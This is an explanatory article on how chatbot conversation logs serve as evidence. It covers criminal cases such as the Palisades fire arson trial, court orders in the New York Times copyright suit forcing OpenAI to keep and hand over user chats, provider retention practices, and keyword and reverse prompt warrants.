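A question asked before a crime can be evidence of planning, and Florida prosecutors say they have such a question in the case of Hisham Abugharbieh. They charged him in April 2026 with two counts of first-degree murder. The alleged victims, Zamil Limon and Nahida Bristy, were graduate students at the University of South Florida, and one of them was his roommate.

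According to the affidavit that Levenson quotes, Abugharbieh asked ChatGPT on 13 April, days before the students disappeared, what would happen if someone put a human in a black garbage bag and threw it in a dumpster. ChatGPT answered that this sounded dangerous, and he replied, "How would they find out." Officials later found Limon's body in a garbage bag. They also found human remains in a second bag, but had not confirmed whose they were when CNN published Levenson's report.

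If the prosecution can prove when the question was asked and that Abugharbieh typed it, the question would be stronger evidence of planning than anything in Walshe's search history. Walshe could say that he found his wife dead and panicked, but that explanation doesn't work for a question about disposing of a body asked while both students were still alive. Something like the log is needed to show that a person was thinking about that method beforehand, because the bag can show only how someone disposed of Limon's body.

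The other questions vary widely in their value as evidence. Abugharbieh allegedly asked whether he could legally keep a gun at home without a licence and whether a car's identification number could be changed. Either could relate to a plan, but people also ask such things for ordinary reasons. On 19 April, after the disappearances, he allegedly asked whether anyone had survived a sniper's bullet to the head and whether his neighbours would hear his gun. If the students were already dead, those questions could not have helped him plan to kill them. On 23 April he allegedly asked what "missing endangered adult" means. A missing student's roommate could easily have seen that phrase in a police notice.

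Levenson does not explain how police obtained the conversation. At the time of the report, Abugharbieh had not entered a plea, and a court had ordered him held without bond. The quotations come from an affidavit in which prosecutors selected facts to justify a charge, and his lawyers have not yet had the chance to put the questions in context.

Context will be a much larger problem in the case of Phoenix Ikner. A gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder, according to the local public broadcaster WFSU (2025). OpenAI says that after learning of the shooting, it identified an account it believed was his and gave the information to police.

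The record contains more than 13,000 messages, and prosecutors have listed some 200 of them, about 1.5 percent, as possible exhibits. A small selection can be fair, because most messages in a long chat history will have nothing to do with a crime. But 200 messages about guns or violence look very different if they are nearly all the person wrote than if they are scattered among thousands about coursework and relationships. The defence has to read the rest to find out whether the selection misrepresents the defendant, and a jury that sees only the exhibits can't judge this for itself.

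Any messages sent before the shooting would be relevant mainly to planning and state of mind. First-degree murder usually requires the prosecution to prove premeditation, and witnesses to an attack that lasted less than five minutes can say little about the gunman's thinking in the weeks before it. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave the suspect "significant advice".

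No jury has yet heard this evidence. The court first set Ikner's trial for November 2025, then moved it to March 2026 and then to October 2026. Chaney (2026), in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*, reported a further postponement to June 2027. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty.

### Jonathan Rinderknecht and the Palisades fire

Jonathan Rinderknecht's case is the fullest test so far of what a chatbot log can add to a prosecution, because two juries have heard it and reached very different results. The Palisades fire killed 12 people in Los Angeles in January 2025 and destroyed thousands of structures. Investigators concluded that it was a continuation of the much smaller Lachman fire, which began just after midnight on New Year's Day. Firefighters thought they had put out the earlier fire, but it smouldered underground until strong winds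 revived it on 7 January.

According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Jonathan Rinderknecht*, a grand jury indicted Rinderknecht in October 2025 on three counts: destroying property by fire, arson affecting property used in interstate commerce, and setting timber on fire. He pleaded not guilty.

Prosecutors had a substantial case without the ChatGPT evidence. *Criminal Complaint* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025) contains an affidavit by an agent of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that investigates arson. According to the affidavit, Rinderknecht was working as an Uber driver that night and walked up to a hilltop clearing after dropping off a passenger. A camera first recorded the fire at 12:12:01 a.m., and he tried to call 911 half a minute later. Location data for his calls put him within about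 30 to 40 feet of where the fire started, and he stayed in the clearing for over a minute while it grew.

He later told investigators that he first saw the fire from much farther down the trail. Agents also found a lighter with his DNA on it in his car. They found no other phones near the clearing in data from two phone networks, but a third network, Verizon, no longer had its records. The Justice Department's arrest announcement, *Florida Man Arrested on Federal Criminal Complaint*, set out the case without mentioning ChatGPT.

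The most important exchange with the chatbot took place minutes after the fire began. Rinderknecht finally got through to 911 at about 12:17 a.m., and during the call he asked ChatGPT whether a person is to blame "if a fire is lift [sic] because of your cigarettes". ChatGPT answered yes and explained why. Investigators had a three-minute recording he made of his phone's screen, which captured both this exchange and his attempts to call 911.

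The agent concluded that Rinderknecht wanted to create evidence that he had tried to help and that the fire had an innocent cause. The recording supports this better than the question does, since few people would think to record their screen during an emergency. But someone who had dropped a cigarette and feared blame might ask the same question and also want proof of having called for help. According to the affidavit, a cigarette was not the cause, given the weather and because the fire had grown too quickly. Rinderknecht had given conflicting answers about whether he smoked on the hillside that night.

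In the Palisades Fire arson trial, prosecutors used the defendant's older ChatGPT conversations to show motive and state of mind. In July 2024 he had asked for a painting of a burning forest, with poor people struggling to get past a gate while the rich laughed and danced on the other side. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026) reported that he repeatedly asked for pictures of a city engulfed in flames and floods, and cursed at the chatbot when it told him the scenes were too violent. He also asked it, "Why am I so angry all the time?" (Hannah, Watt and Andone, *The Palisades Fire arson trial ended in a jury deadlock and mistrial*).

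These requests fit the prosecution's theory that he resented the wealthy and was angry at the world, but they are weak evidence that he set a fire. The July picture shows the rich as villains watching the world burn. Many people who would never commit arson share that view of inequality, and artists have painted burning cities for centuries. His Uber passengers testified that he had been enraged and irritable, so jurors could learn about his mood without the log. The log added a record of his interest in images of fire, starting months before the Lachman fire.

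In November 2024 Rinderknecht told ChatGPT that he had burned his Bible and felt "so liberated". He had already told a family member in August about burning it, so the chat added only how he said it felt. Burning a book is also very different from setting fire to a hillside.

The evidence of concealment was more direct. ABC 7's *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (2026) reported testimony that, shortly after investigators served a search warrant, he asked ChatGPT how to delete all his video messages from iCloud. The timing suggests that he wanted to keep something from them, but people also have private or embarrassing messages unrelated to any crime, so the question could not show what he was hiding. It did show what he wanted to do and when, which investigators could not have learned from a missing message alone.

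At the first trial, in June 2026, the defence argued that fireworks had started the fire. Residents testified to explosions and flashes, and a security guard described teenagers coming down from the trailhead. The defence also stressed that Rinderknecht had called 911 more than a dozen times. His lawyer, Steve Haney, had told Levenson before the trial that "ChatGPT logs are neither a confession nor a crime scene". He told jurors that the only question was whether the government could prove that his client had set the fire.

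The jury deadlocked, with ten voting to acquit and two to convict, and the judge declared a mistrial. One of the ten said afterwards that there was "just not enough proof". The jurors had seen evidence of Rinderknecht's anger, his pictures and his question about cigarettes, but for most of them it did not settle how the fire had started.

A second jury convicted him on 20 November 2026 on the two counts other than the timber charge. *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that he faces five to 40 years in prison. The judge will sentence him on 17 March 2027, according to *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

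The chatbot log probably doesn't explain by itself why the retrial ended in a conviction, since similar evidence had failed to persuade most of the first jury. *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (Eastman, 2026), a legal blog post, reported that jurors cited Rinderknecht's own testimony as key evidence.

Haney told reporters that at the retrial the prosecution put forward a theory that a cigarette caused the fire, after previously saying that Rinderknecht had used a lighter. If he is right, the prosecution's use of the ChatGPT question may have changed too. Prosecutors had presented it as an attempt to plant a false explanation, but under the cigarette theory it could be a worried question about what had really happened. The question fits either account, so jurors needed other evidence to choose between them.

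### Aurora Tila and the victim's own questions

A victim's logs can also help prosecutors. Aurora Tila was 13 when she fell to her death from a building in Piacenza, Italy, in October 2024. A court convicted her former boyfriend, who was 15 when she died, of murdering her. Questions she had asked ChatGPT helped prove that he had been stalking her.

Stalking is unusually hard to prove after the victim has died. Under Italian law, repeated threats or harassment must have caused the victim lasting anxiety, made them fear for their safety or that of someone close to them, or forced them to change how they live. A stalker's messages can show what he did, but the effect is often known mainly to the victim, who can no longer testify. Friends and relatives may remember that she seemed frightened, but they can report only what she chose to tell them. A question to a chatbot can record that fear at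 the time, before anyone had a criminal case in mind.

Other evidence often can't replace this contribution, because people ask a chatbot about things they are not ready to tell anyone else. Chats are useful against suspects for the same reason. Mike Morgan, a lawyer whom TechSpot quotes on R.K.C.'s case, made this point about teenagers. He said a fifteen-year-old may tell a chatbot what he would keep from a parent or therapist, "without realizing that it could end up in a defense expert's report". R.K.C. claimed to have been harmed, and the companies he had sued searched through his chats.

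## 2025 and 2026: how long conversations are kept, and the court order that stopped deletion

R.K.C. was a party to the lawsuit in which his chats were disclosed, but The New York Times sought the conversations of people uninvolved in its copyright case against OpenAI. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep these conversations, including those that users had deleted.

The Times sued in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied millions of its articles to train its models and that ChatGPT repeated some of that text to users. Other news publishers and groups of authors brought similar suits, which the federal court in Manhattan handles together. The users' conversations matter as evidence because they could show how often ChatGPT gave people the newspapers' words. They are also relevant to OpenAI's main defence, fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's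 consent.

### The order of 13 May 2025

A company that is sued in the United States must stop routinely deleting material that may be relevant to the case, a duty lawyers call a litigation hold. The Times reminded OpenAI of this duty in a January 2024 letter. In a later motion, the Times and its fellow publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say that OpenAI kept deleting chats and that, a year after the letter, they asked the court to step in.

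Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. But at the hearing in January 2025 she asked whether it could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or make them anonymous. OpenAI said it was reluctant to accept a blanket rule, citing privacy laws around the world. By May it still had not told her whether it would set the chats aside without an order, and the publishers had given her information suggesting that it was deleting a significant number of them. Wang's *Order* (2025), a two-page ruling dated 13 May, directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs (stored records of what users typed and what ChatGPT answered) that it would otherwise delete, whether at a user's request or because of a privacy law.

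Two days later, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that the deleted chats could add nothing useful because it was already keeping tens of billions of others, and that saving them was disproportionate to the needs of the case. Wang's second *Order* (2025), dated 16 May, rejected the request and returned to a hypothetical she had described in January, in which a user who has found a way to get Times articles from ChatGPT without paying hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything.

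If many people behave like that, the surviving chats give a misleading picture, however many there are. Suppose that users get around a paywall in 1,000 out of a million conversations, and that they delete half of those but only a tenth of the rest. The true rate is 0.1 percent, but the rate among the surviving chats is about 0.056 percent, so even a large sample of them will understate the true rate by nearly half.

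Those figures are invented, and nobody had measured the real ones when Wang ruled. OpenAI called the publishers' theory "unsupported speculation". People also delete chats about their health, their relationships or a surprise party. Without deciding whether the deleted chats were different, Wang asked both sides to suggest a way to find out. She kept the order in place meanwhile, because relevance and proportionality were still unresolved and she saw insufficient cause to change it. OpenAI later searched some of its recent logs as part of a court-ordered test, but the results are redacted in the public version of the publishers' motion.

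Judge Sidney Stein, the district judge who reviews Wang's rulings, left the order standing on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright. That is a low standard, because a judge may draw the inference without determining how many such users exist.

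ChatGPT's users had no say in the order. OpenAI did not tell them about it until 5 June, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* (2025), so for about three weeks people were deleting chats that OpenAI was under orders to keep. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that at a hearing on 27 May, Wang tried to calm concerns by repeatedly saying that the order was not permanent and the data would not become public, and that she told OpenAI to show customers the transcript.

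### OpenAI's retention periods and the customers who were exempt

The order did not reach every customer. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), a page from June 2025 that the company updated that October, sets out its usual retention period for each service and whether the order changed it:

| Service | OpenAI's usual practice, June to October 2025 | Did the order apply? |
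|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Erases deleted chats within 30 days, with legal and security exceptions | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Erases deleted or unsaved chats within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators choose how long to keep chats; OpenAI erases deleted ones within 30 days, with a legal exception | No |
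| API, the service that other companies build into their own software | Removes prompts and answers from its logs after 30 days, with a legal exception | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | Never logs prompts or answers | No, because nothing exists to keep |

The order also covered temporary chats. OpenAI had told the court that it did not control the logs of its Enterprise customers, and Wang confirmed at the May hearing that she was leaving those logs out of the order. A large company or a university could therefore still have its chats erased on schedule, while an individual paying for ChatGPT Plus could not. Simon Willison, a software engineer quoted by VentureBeat, thought that companies paying for the API might move to providers whose retention promises the order did not affect.

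OpenAI keeps consumer chats by default, and the 30-day limit applies only after a user deletes one. In 2025 the publishers asked for a sample reaching back to December 2022, so OpenAI evidently still had conversations from ChatGPT's first weeks.

### What OpenAI still holds

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025. The two sides negotiated the change, and Wang approved it on 9 October in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also keep saving chats from accounts linked to web domains the publishers named, most of them small news sites, wherever the users are.

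OpenAI describes the remaining material as user data from April to September 2025. The period probably starts before the 13 May order because a chat deleted in mid-April could still have been awaiting erasure when the order was issued. The company says that only a small, audited legal and security team can access the data, that it can use the data only to meet legal obligations, and that it is not giving it to the Times or anyone else "at this time".

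A criminal warrant is also a legal obligation, so OpenAI's description does not rule out a search of this store for a named suspect's deleted chats, if a judge found probable cause and the warrant covered them. The copyright dispute may therefore have preserved evidence of unrelated offences.

The parties still dispute how complete the store of logs is. The publishers allege that OpenAI went on deleting logs after 13 May and took no steps to comply, having concluded that compliance would be hard. That is hard to reconcile with Wang's remark on 16 May that OpenAI had already begun to take the necessary steps. By February 2026 she was less sure, and referred to an "ongoing issue about how and whether my May 13 order was complied with". In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI by, among other things, telling the jury that it had deleted billions of logs. OpenAI replied in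 August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Someone who deleted a chat in the summer of 2025 cannot know whether OpenAI still has it.

The publishers also object to deletions made before the order. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) quotes a filing in which they accused OpenAI of destroying roughly a third of all conversation data in the month after the Times sued. OpenAI answered that there had been unusually few conversations around New Year. The publishers called this irrelevant, and it does not explain why OpenAI deleted so large a share of the conversations.

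### From 20 million conversations to 108 million

Besides the order to keep chats, OpenAI faced requests to hand them over to its opponents in the lawsuit. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. In July 2025 the publishers sought a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, with names and other private details removed, and the publishers accepted that number while reserving the right to ask for more.

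In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99 percent of the sample had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's answers copied the publishers' articles, and said the publishers conceded this. If so, fewer than 2,000 of the conversations were direct evidence of copying, and the rest belonged to people who had no part in the lawsuit.

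Wang's November *Order* (2025) required OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations. She found that OpenAI had not explained why removing identifying details and the court's existing limits on who may see the evidence were not enough to protect users. She also relied on a similar California case, in which music publishers had obtained an entire sample of five million records from Anthropic. OpenAI objects that Anthropic had been willing to hand those over, so the case is little guide to how a court should treat a company that resists. In December Wang refused to reconsider.

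Stein upheld her ruling on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he reasoned that even a conversation that copies nothing may help to decide whether OpenAI's use was fair. If a company says copying is rare, its opponents can't check that claim if they see only the conversations that contain copying. They also can't check a search that OpenAI designed and ran. These are good reasons to let the other side examine a whole sample, but they don't by themselves show that the sample has to contain 20 million conversations.

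Stein agreed with Wang that three measures protected privacy sufficiently: cutting tens of billions of logs to 20 million, removing identifying details, and the protective order, which limits what the parties may do with evidence. The smaller sample makes it unlikely that any particular person's chat is included, but it doesn't protect the people whose chats are. Removing identifying details is difficult, because someone describing an unusual illness in a small town may be recognisable without a name. OpenAI's December *Memorandum of Law* (2025) cites a well-known article by the legal scholar Paul Ohm on how anonymisation fails. OpenAI removed so much from the sample that, according to the publishers, Wang called the result "unusable" in January. The most revealing conversations tend to need the most editing, which can remove evidence as well as identifying details.

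OpenAI also relied on a 2010 appeal decision about secretly recorded phone calls in the case of the insider-trading defendant Raj Rajaratnam. Stein rejected the comparison because those calls came from wiretaps that might have been illegal, whereas ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody questioned its right to keep them. His reasoning resembles the third-party doctrine, although this was a civil dispute rather than a police search. The reasoning fits the 20 million conversations, which came from logs that OpenAI had retained. It would fit much less well if the publishers asked for the chats held back from deletion in 2025, since those users had told OpenAI to delete them. Stein also found no legal authority requiring Wang to choose the method that intruded least on users.

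Two months later, on 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*, 2026). Together with the first 20 million, these make up the 108 million logs that Christakis cites in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the additional 88 million are a better place to look for copying because they date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. Wang left the privacy terms to a confidential settlement conference (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026).

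The publishers say that the 78 million already existed as a de-identified set when OpenAI was telling the court how costly it would be to prepare even 20 million. OpenAI says that these are copies from the same body of conversations as the first sample, not a new source of data. Even by OpenAI's account, internal datasets outside the chat history held copies of users' chats. If OpenAI copied a conversation before the user deleted it, the deletion may not have removed the copy.

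Like OpenAI, Microsoft is handing over logs in the litigation. Belanger reports that the company, which the Times is also suing, has agreed to share 8.1 million conversations from its Copilot assistant.

### How a preservation request overrides deletion

A litigation hold and a police preservation request both stop a provider from erasing data on schedule. A hold binds a company that is in a lawsuit or expects one, and it can cover millions of people and last as long as the case. A preservation request usually concerns particular accounts and lasts 90 days, and it can be renewed once. OpenAI's deletion promises include an exception for legal requirements, so complying with either does not break them.

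Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advise businesses to build systems that can pause deletion for one user, region or product. A company that can do this has a much better argument against an order to keep every user's data.

Anthropic received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts from July to December 2025, more than three times the number of demands it received for content. The requests covered about four accounts each on average, so some must have concerned more than a single suspect's account. Anthropic's report does not say how many requests the agencies followed up with a warrant, and the figures can't show how many of the 29 users had tried to delete something.

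The effect of a request depends on what data the provider has when the request arrives. Suppose a user deletes an incriminating chat on day 1, police send the provider a preservation request on day 20, and a judge issues a warrant on day 80. The table compares the outcome for an ordinary ChatGPT account with the outcome for an app that a business built on OpenAI's zero-retention service.

| Day | Ordinary account, erased within 30 days | App using zero data retention |
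|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chat leaves the user's history, but OpenAI still has a copy | The user deletes the chat in the app; OpenAI never stored it |
| 20 | OpenAI must save the copy if it has not yet erased it | OpenAI has no chat to save |
| 31 | The normal deadline for erasure passes, but the saved copy remains | No change |
| 80 | The warrant obtains the chat | The warrant obtains no chat from OpenAI |

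On the ordinary account, the outcome depends on the preservation request. Without it, OpenAI would have erased the chat about seven weeks before the warrant. A request sent on day 40 would have been too late. The request expires on day 110, so a warrant that took four months would also fail unless police renewed the request. Because "within 30 days" is a maximum, OpenAI might have erased the chat before day 20 and left the police with nothing.

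The request also covers only what exists on the day it arrives. If the same user wrote a second chat on day 25 and deleted it the next day, OpenAI could erase it by day 56, and the warrant on day 80 would yield only the first chat. Police who expect a suspect to keep talking to the chatbot need a new request or an earlier warrant.

With zero retention, investigators have to look elsewhere. The business that runs the app may have stored the conversation on its own servers, and the user's phone may contain traces of it. On an ordinary account, if the provider's monitoring had flagged the chat and the provider had kept it under a policy like Anthropic's two-year rule, it would still be there on day 80 even if no one had sent a preservation request.

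### Laws that push towards deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it only as long as that purpose requires. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with an exception for data needed in legal claims. Wang's order of May 2025 applied even where privacy laws called for deletion, so for more than four months OpenAI was under a US court order to keep European users' chats while European rules prohibited keeping data without a good reason. The October agreement eased that conflict by letting OpenAI delete most of the European data. It did not extend this to chats already saved from users in the United States.

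A bill before New Jersey's legislature, Assembly Bill A5607, would generally prevent chatbot providers from keeping chat logs for more than two years, according to Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. It would also ban the sale of logs and restrict their use for advertising, training and profiling, with penalties of $5,000 per violation. Its sponsors introduced it on 5 October 2026, and an Assembly committee approved it two weeks later by five votes to one, with one abstention. In mid-November it was before another committee. It still needs to pass both chambers and be signed by the governor.

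The limit would mainly affect conversations that people leave in their accounts for years. It would make little difference to chats that users delete, since OpenAI and Anthropic already promise to erase most of those within 30 days. It might also shorten the seven years for which Anthropic can keep its monitoring scores for flagged chats, if the final law includes those scores in its definition of the log. Old cases would become harder to investigate. Detectives who first identified a suspect three years after a killing could no longer expect the provider to have what that person asked at the time, unless someone had sent a preservation request before the two years ran out.

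## 2025 and 2026: warrants for prompts and the Supreme Court's Chatrie ruling

Preservation requests and ordinary warrants for chat logs usually start with an account. In the 2025 Hoehner case in Maine, federal agents instead started with a suspect's prompts and needed OpenAI to find the account used to send them.

### The first known federal warrant to OpenAI

The agents, from the Department of Homeland Security's Homeland Security Investigations, wanted to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web, where special software hides who runs a site. While chatting there with an undercover agent, he mentioned that he used ChatGPT. According to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, the administrator described particular prompts and shared all or part of the answers. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*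 reports that one prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek. The administrator also pasted into the chat part of a comic poem about the song "Y.M.C.A.", written in the style of Donald Trump.

None of this had any apparent connection with the alleged crimes, but it was distinctive. Although several people might ask about Sherlock Holmes and Star Trek, ChatGPT composes a new answer each time. A long answer is therefore close to unique, and a copy of it can identify a single conversation. Search results are much less useful for this, since many people who type the same words will see similar links.

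Accounts of what the agents asked for conflict. According to the Forbes report that revealed the warrant, which Pfefferkorn quotes, they asked for details of the person's other conversations, the names and addresses on the account, and payment data. Gizmodo says the government did not ask for identifying information because it believed it already knew who he was. Agents had pieced together a profile from his remarks to the undercover agent, including his statement that he was too heavy to join the military, which recruiters had confirmed. The Forbes list is more specific and probably more accurate. Even with a suspect in mind, agents had reason to want the name on the account, because a match would connect him to the administrator without relying on their profile. OpenAI sent them a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

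Pfefferkorn thinks the warrant was properly limited to one person. It covered only the account that had entered a specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy answers. OpenAI may still have had to search many accounts to find the match, but agents already had evidence connecting whoever received those answers to the sites, so they had grounds to suspect anyone the search found. They would not have such grounds to suspect everyone who had looked up a particular street address, who Pfefferkorn says could include party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

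The warrant was less narrow in the conversations it covered. If agents obtained the suspect's other chats, as Forbes's list suggests, they could read about parts of his life unrelated to the sites.

### Growth in government demands

Pfefferkorn predicted that news of the warrant would bring OpenAI more demands, as other agencies learned that the company had useful data and would hand it over. Requests of all kinds had already about doubled between the first and second halves of 2024, to 71, and they reached 794 in the first half of 2026. The table gives the companies' figures for selected half-years.

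| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Content requests to OpenAI rose almost sixfold between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, then nearly doubled in the next six months. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 77 percent of content requests (10 of 13) in the second half of 2024 and 83 percent a year later. Over the same period, the share for non-content requests fell from 75 to 65 percent, according to OpenAI's later report. OpenAI does not explain in its reports why some requests led to no disclosure. It may have rejected them, the police may have withdrawn them,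 or it may have had no matching data.

Anthropic provided data in response to both content requests it received, which covered eight accounts, and to seven of the 20 non-content requests. These numbers are far too small to show a trend. They may also leave out demands for business customers' conversations, because Anthropic asks agencies to send those directly to the customer where possible.

These counts don't show which crimes the police were investigating or whether the data helped, and they leave out conversations that a company reported on its own initiative. They also exclude US national security demands, which the government lets companies publish only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249, so the true number could be zero or exceed the 75 ordinary content requests.

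The counts are least informative about reverse warrants. If police asked OpenAI to check every account for a particular question and the search matched eight people, the demand would count as one request, and the report would not show that OpenAI had searched everyone else's chats.

### Search-term warrants in Colorado and Pennsylvania

Police have for years used reverse warrants on Google searches, known as keyword warrants. Two state supreme courts have ruled on evidence obtained with them.

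The Colorado case began with a fire that killed five people at a house in Denver in August 2020. A neighbour's camera had filmed three masked people with what looked like a gas canister. After more than two months and at least 23 warrants, the police still had no suspects. They reasoned that the arsonists had chosen the house deliberately and would have looked up the address. They asked Google who had searched for any of nine versions of the address in the 15 days before the fire (*People v. Seymour*, Colorado Supreme Court, 2023).

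Google refused the first warrant because it demanded names, birth dates and other personal details at once, and refused a second warrant that asked for two days of location data instead. The third asked for an anonymised list with network addresses, and Google produced 61 searches by eight accounts. Five accounts had network addresses in Colorado, and police obtained those users' names with another warrant. One user was a relative of the victims, and police ruled out another, which left three suspects. Prosecutors charged Gavin Seymour and two others with murder.

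Seymour asked the courts to exclude the evidence. Four of the seven justices held that the Colorado constitution protected the privacy of his search history, even when it was linked only to a network address. They also held that he had a possessory interest in the history under both the state constitution and the Fourth Amendment, so copying it could count as a seizure. The majority said courts must apply these protections with special care because searches can reveal what a person reads and thinks. But it found the warrant specific enough about what police could search and seize.

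Probable cause was a harder question because police had reason to think that Google's records contained a clue, but no reason to suspect Seymour, or any other particular user, before Google ran the search. The majority assumed, without deciding, that the warrant was defective because it lacked "individualized" probable cause. It still let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. A fifth justice agreed only with the result.

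Justice Monica Márquez dissented, joined by Justice Carlos Samour. The Denver Gazette quoted her warning that these warrants let police "rummage through the private search histories of a billion individuals". The police saw searches from only eight accounts, but Google had to check every user's searches to find them. Her objection is strongest if that automated check counts as a search of every user. The same question arises for phone locations and would arise for prompts.

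In the Pennsylvania case, a man abducted a woman from her home and raped her in July 2016 while her husband was working a night shift. State police asked Google who had searched for her name or address in the week before the attack. Justice Donohue (2025) writes in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* that 14 network addresses matched. At least one was associated with John Kurtz. According to the ABA Journal's *Police can access Google searches without warrant, state supreme court rules*, someone using a network address tied to his home had looked up the victim's address a few hours before the crime. Police then connected him to attacks on other women. A jury convicted him in 2020, and he was sentenced to 59 to 280 years.

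Police had a warrant in the case the Pennsylvania Supreme Court decided in December 2025, and no majority agreed that the warrant was unnecessary, so the ABA Journal's headline overstates the decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (2025) explains that three of the seven justices found no constitutional privacy in search terms, and a fourth said she would agree if she had to decide. The three reasoned that the third-party doctrine applied because people choose to use the internet, whereas a mobile phone creates location records whether its owner wants them or not (Kim, in *Pennsylvania Supreme Court (Opinion Announcing the Judgment of the Court)*). They limited this reasoning to ordinary, unprotected internet searches.

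Chief Justice Todd (2025), in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, saw no need to settle the privacy question because the warrant was valid anyway. Todd reasoned that the attacker had probably planned the crime, since the victim's house was remote and he had come when her husband was out. He had probably used Google in his planning, since almost everyone uses it. Justice Mundy (2025) agreed in the same case that there was probable cause.

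Donohue disagreed on both points. She thought Google searches were practically unavoidable and together formed a "virtual current biography" of the user, so the state constitution protected them. She also found that the police affidavit fell short of probable cause. The reason may be the trooper's theory in the affidavit that the attacker had seen the victim, become obsessed with her and followed her home. A man who had done that would already know where she lived and have less need to look up the address.

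Todd and Donohue both relied on Google's popularity. Todd reasoned that the attacker had therefore likely left a trace there, while Donohue thought it showed that people could hardly avoid telling Google what they wanted to know. Both can be right, but if popularity is enough to establish probable cause, police could justify a keyword warrant for almost any planned crime.

### What a reverse prompt warrant would ask

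Pfefferkorn uses the term "reverse prompt warrant" for a warrant that police use to learn from a chatbot company who entered a particular prompt. The Hoehner warrant took that form but was aimed at one person. After a series of burglaries in which someone opened garage doors from outside, police could use a broader warrant to ask OpenAI for the account of every user in the area who had asked how to do this in the previous month.

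The simplest version would look for exact words. In Denver, nine versions of an address were enough because there are only so many ways to write one, but a question can be phrased in thousands of ways. A search for "open a garage door from outside" would return few innocent people, but it could easily miss the burglar, who might have written "lost my clicker, how do I get the garage up".

Police could instead ask for every prompt with a similar meaning. A program could turn each stored prompt into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. It would do the same with the police's question, rank the stored prompts by how closely their numbers matched, and return all those above a chosen score. The results would probably include both garage questions, as well as questions from people locked out of their homes, homeowners worried about burglars, and perhaps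 a novelist.

Even a very accurate search of this kind could return many innocent people's accounts. Suppose 50 million people used the chatbot during the period and the program wrongly matched one in 100,000. It would return the accounts of 500 innocent people and, at most, one burglar. Limiting the search to one town would help a great deal, but only if the company had reliable location data and the burglar lived nearby.

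Matching on meaning also makes it harder for a judge to control the search. A judge can see from a list of nine addresses what police will get, but can learn very little from a similarity score, and a slightly lower cut-off could bring in thousands more people. If police or the company chose the cut-off after seeing the results, they would be deciding the scope of the search themselves. A judge could reduce the problem by fixing a maximum number of accounts in advance and requiring a further warrant before the company named anyone.

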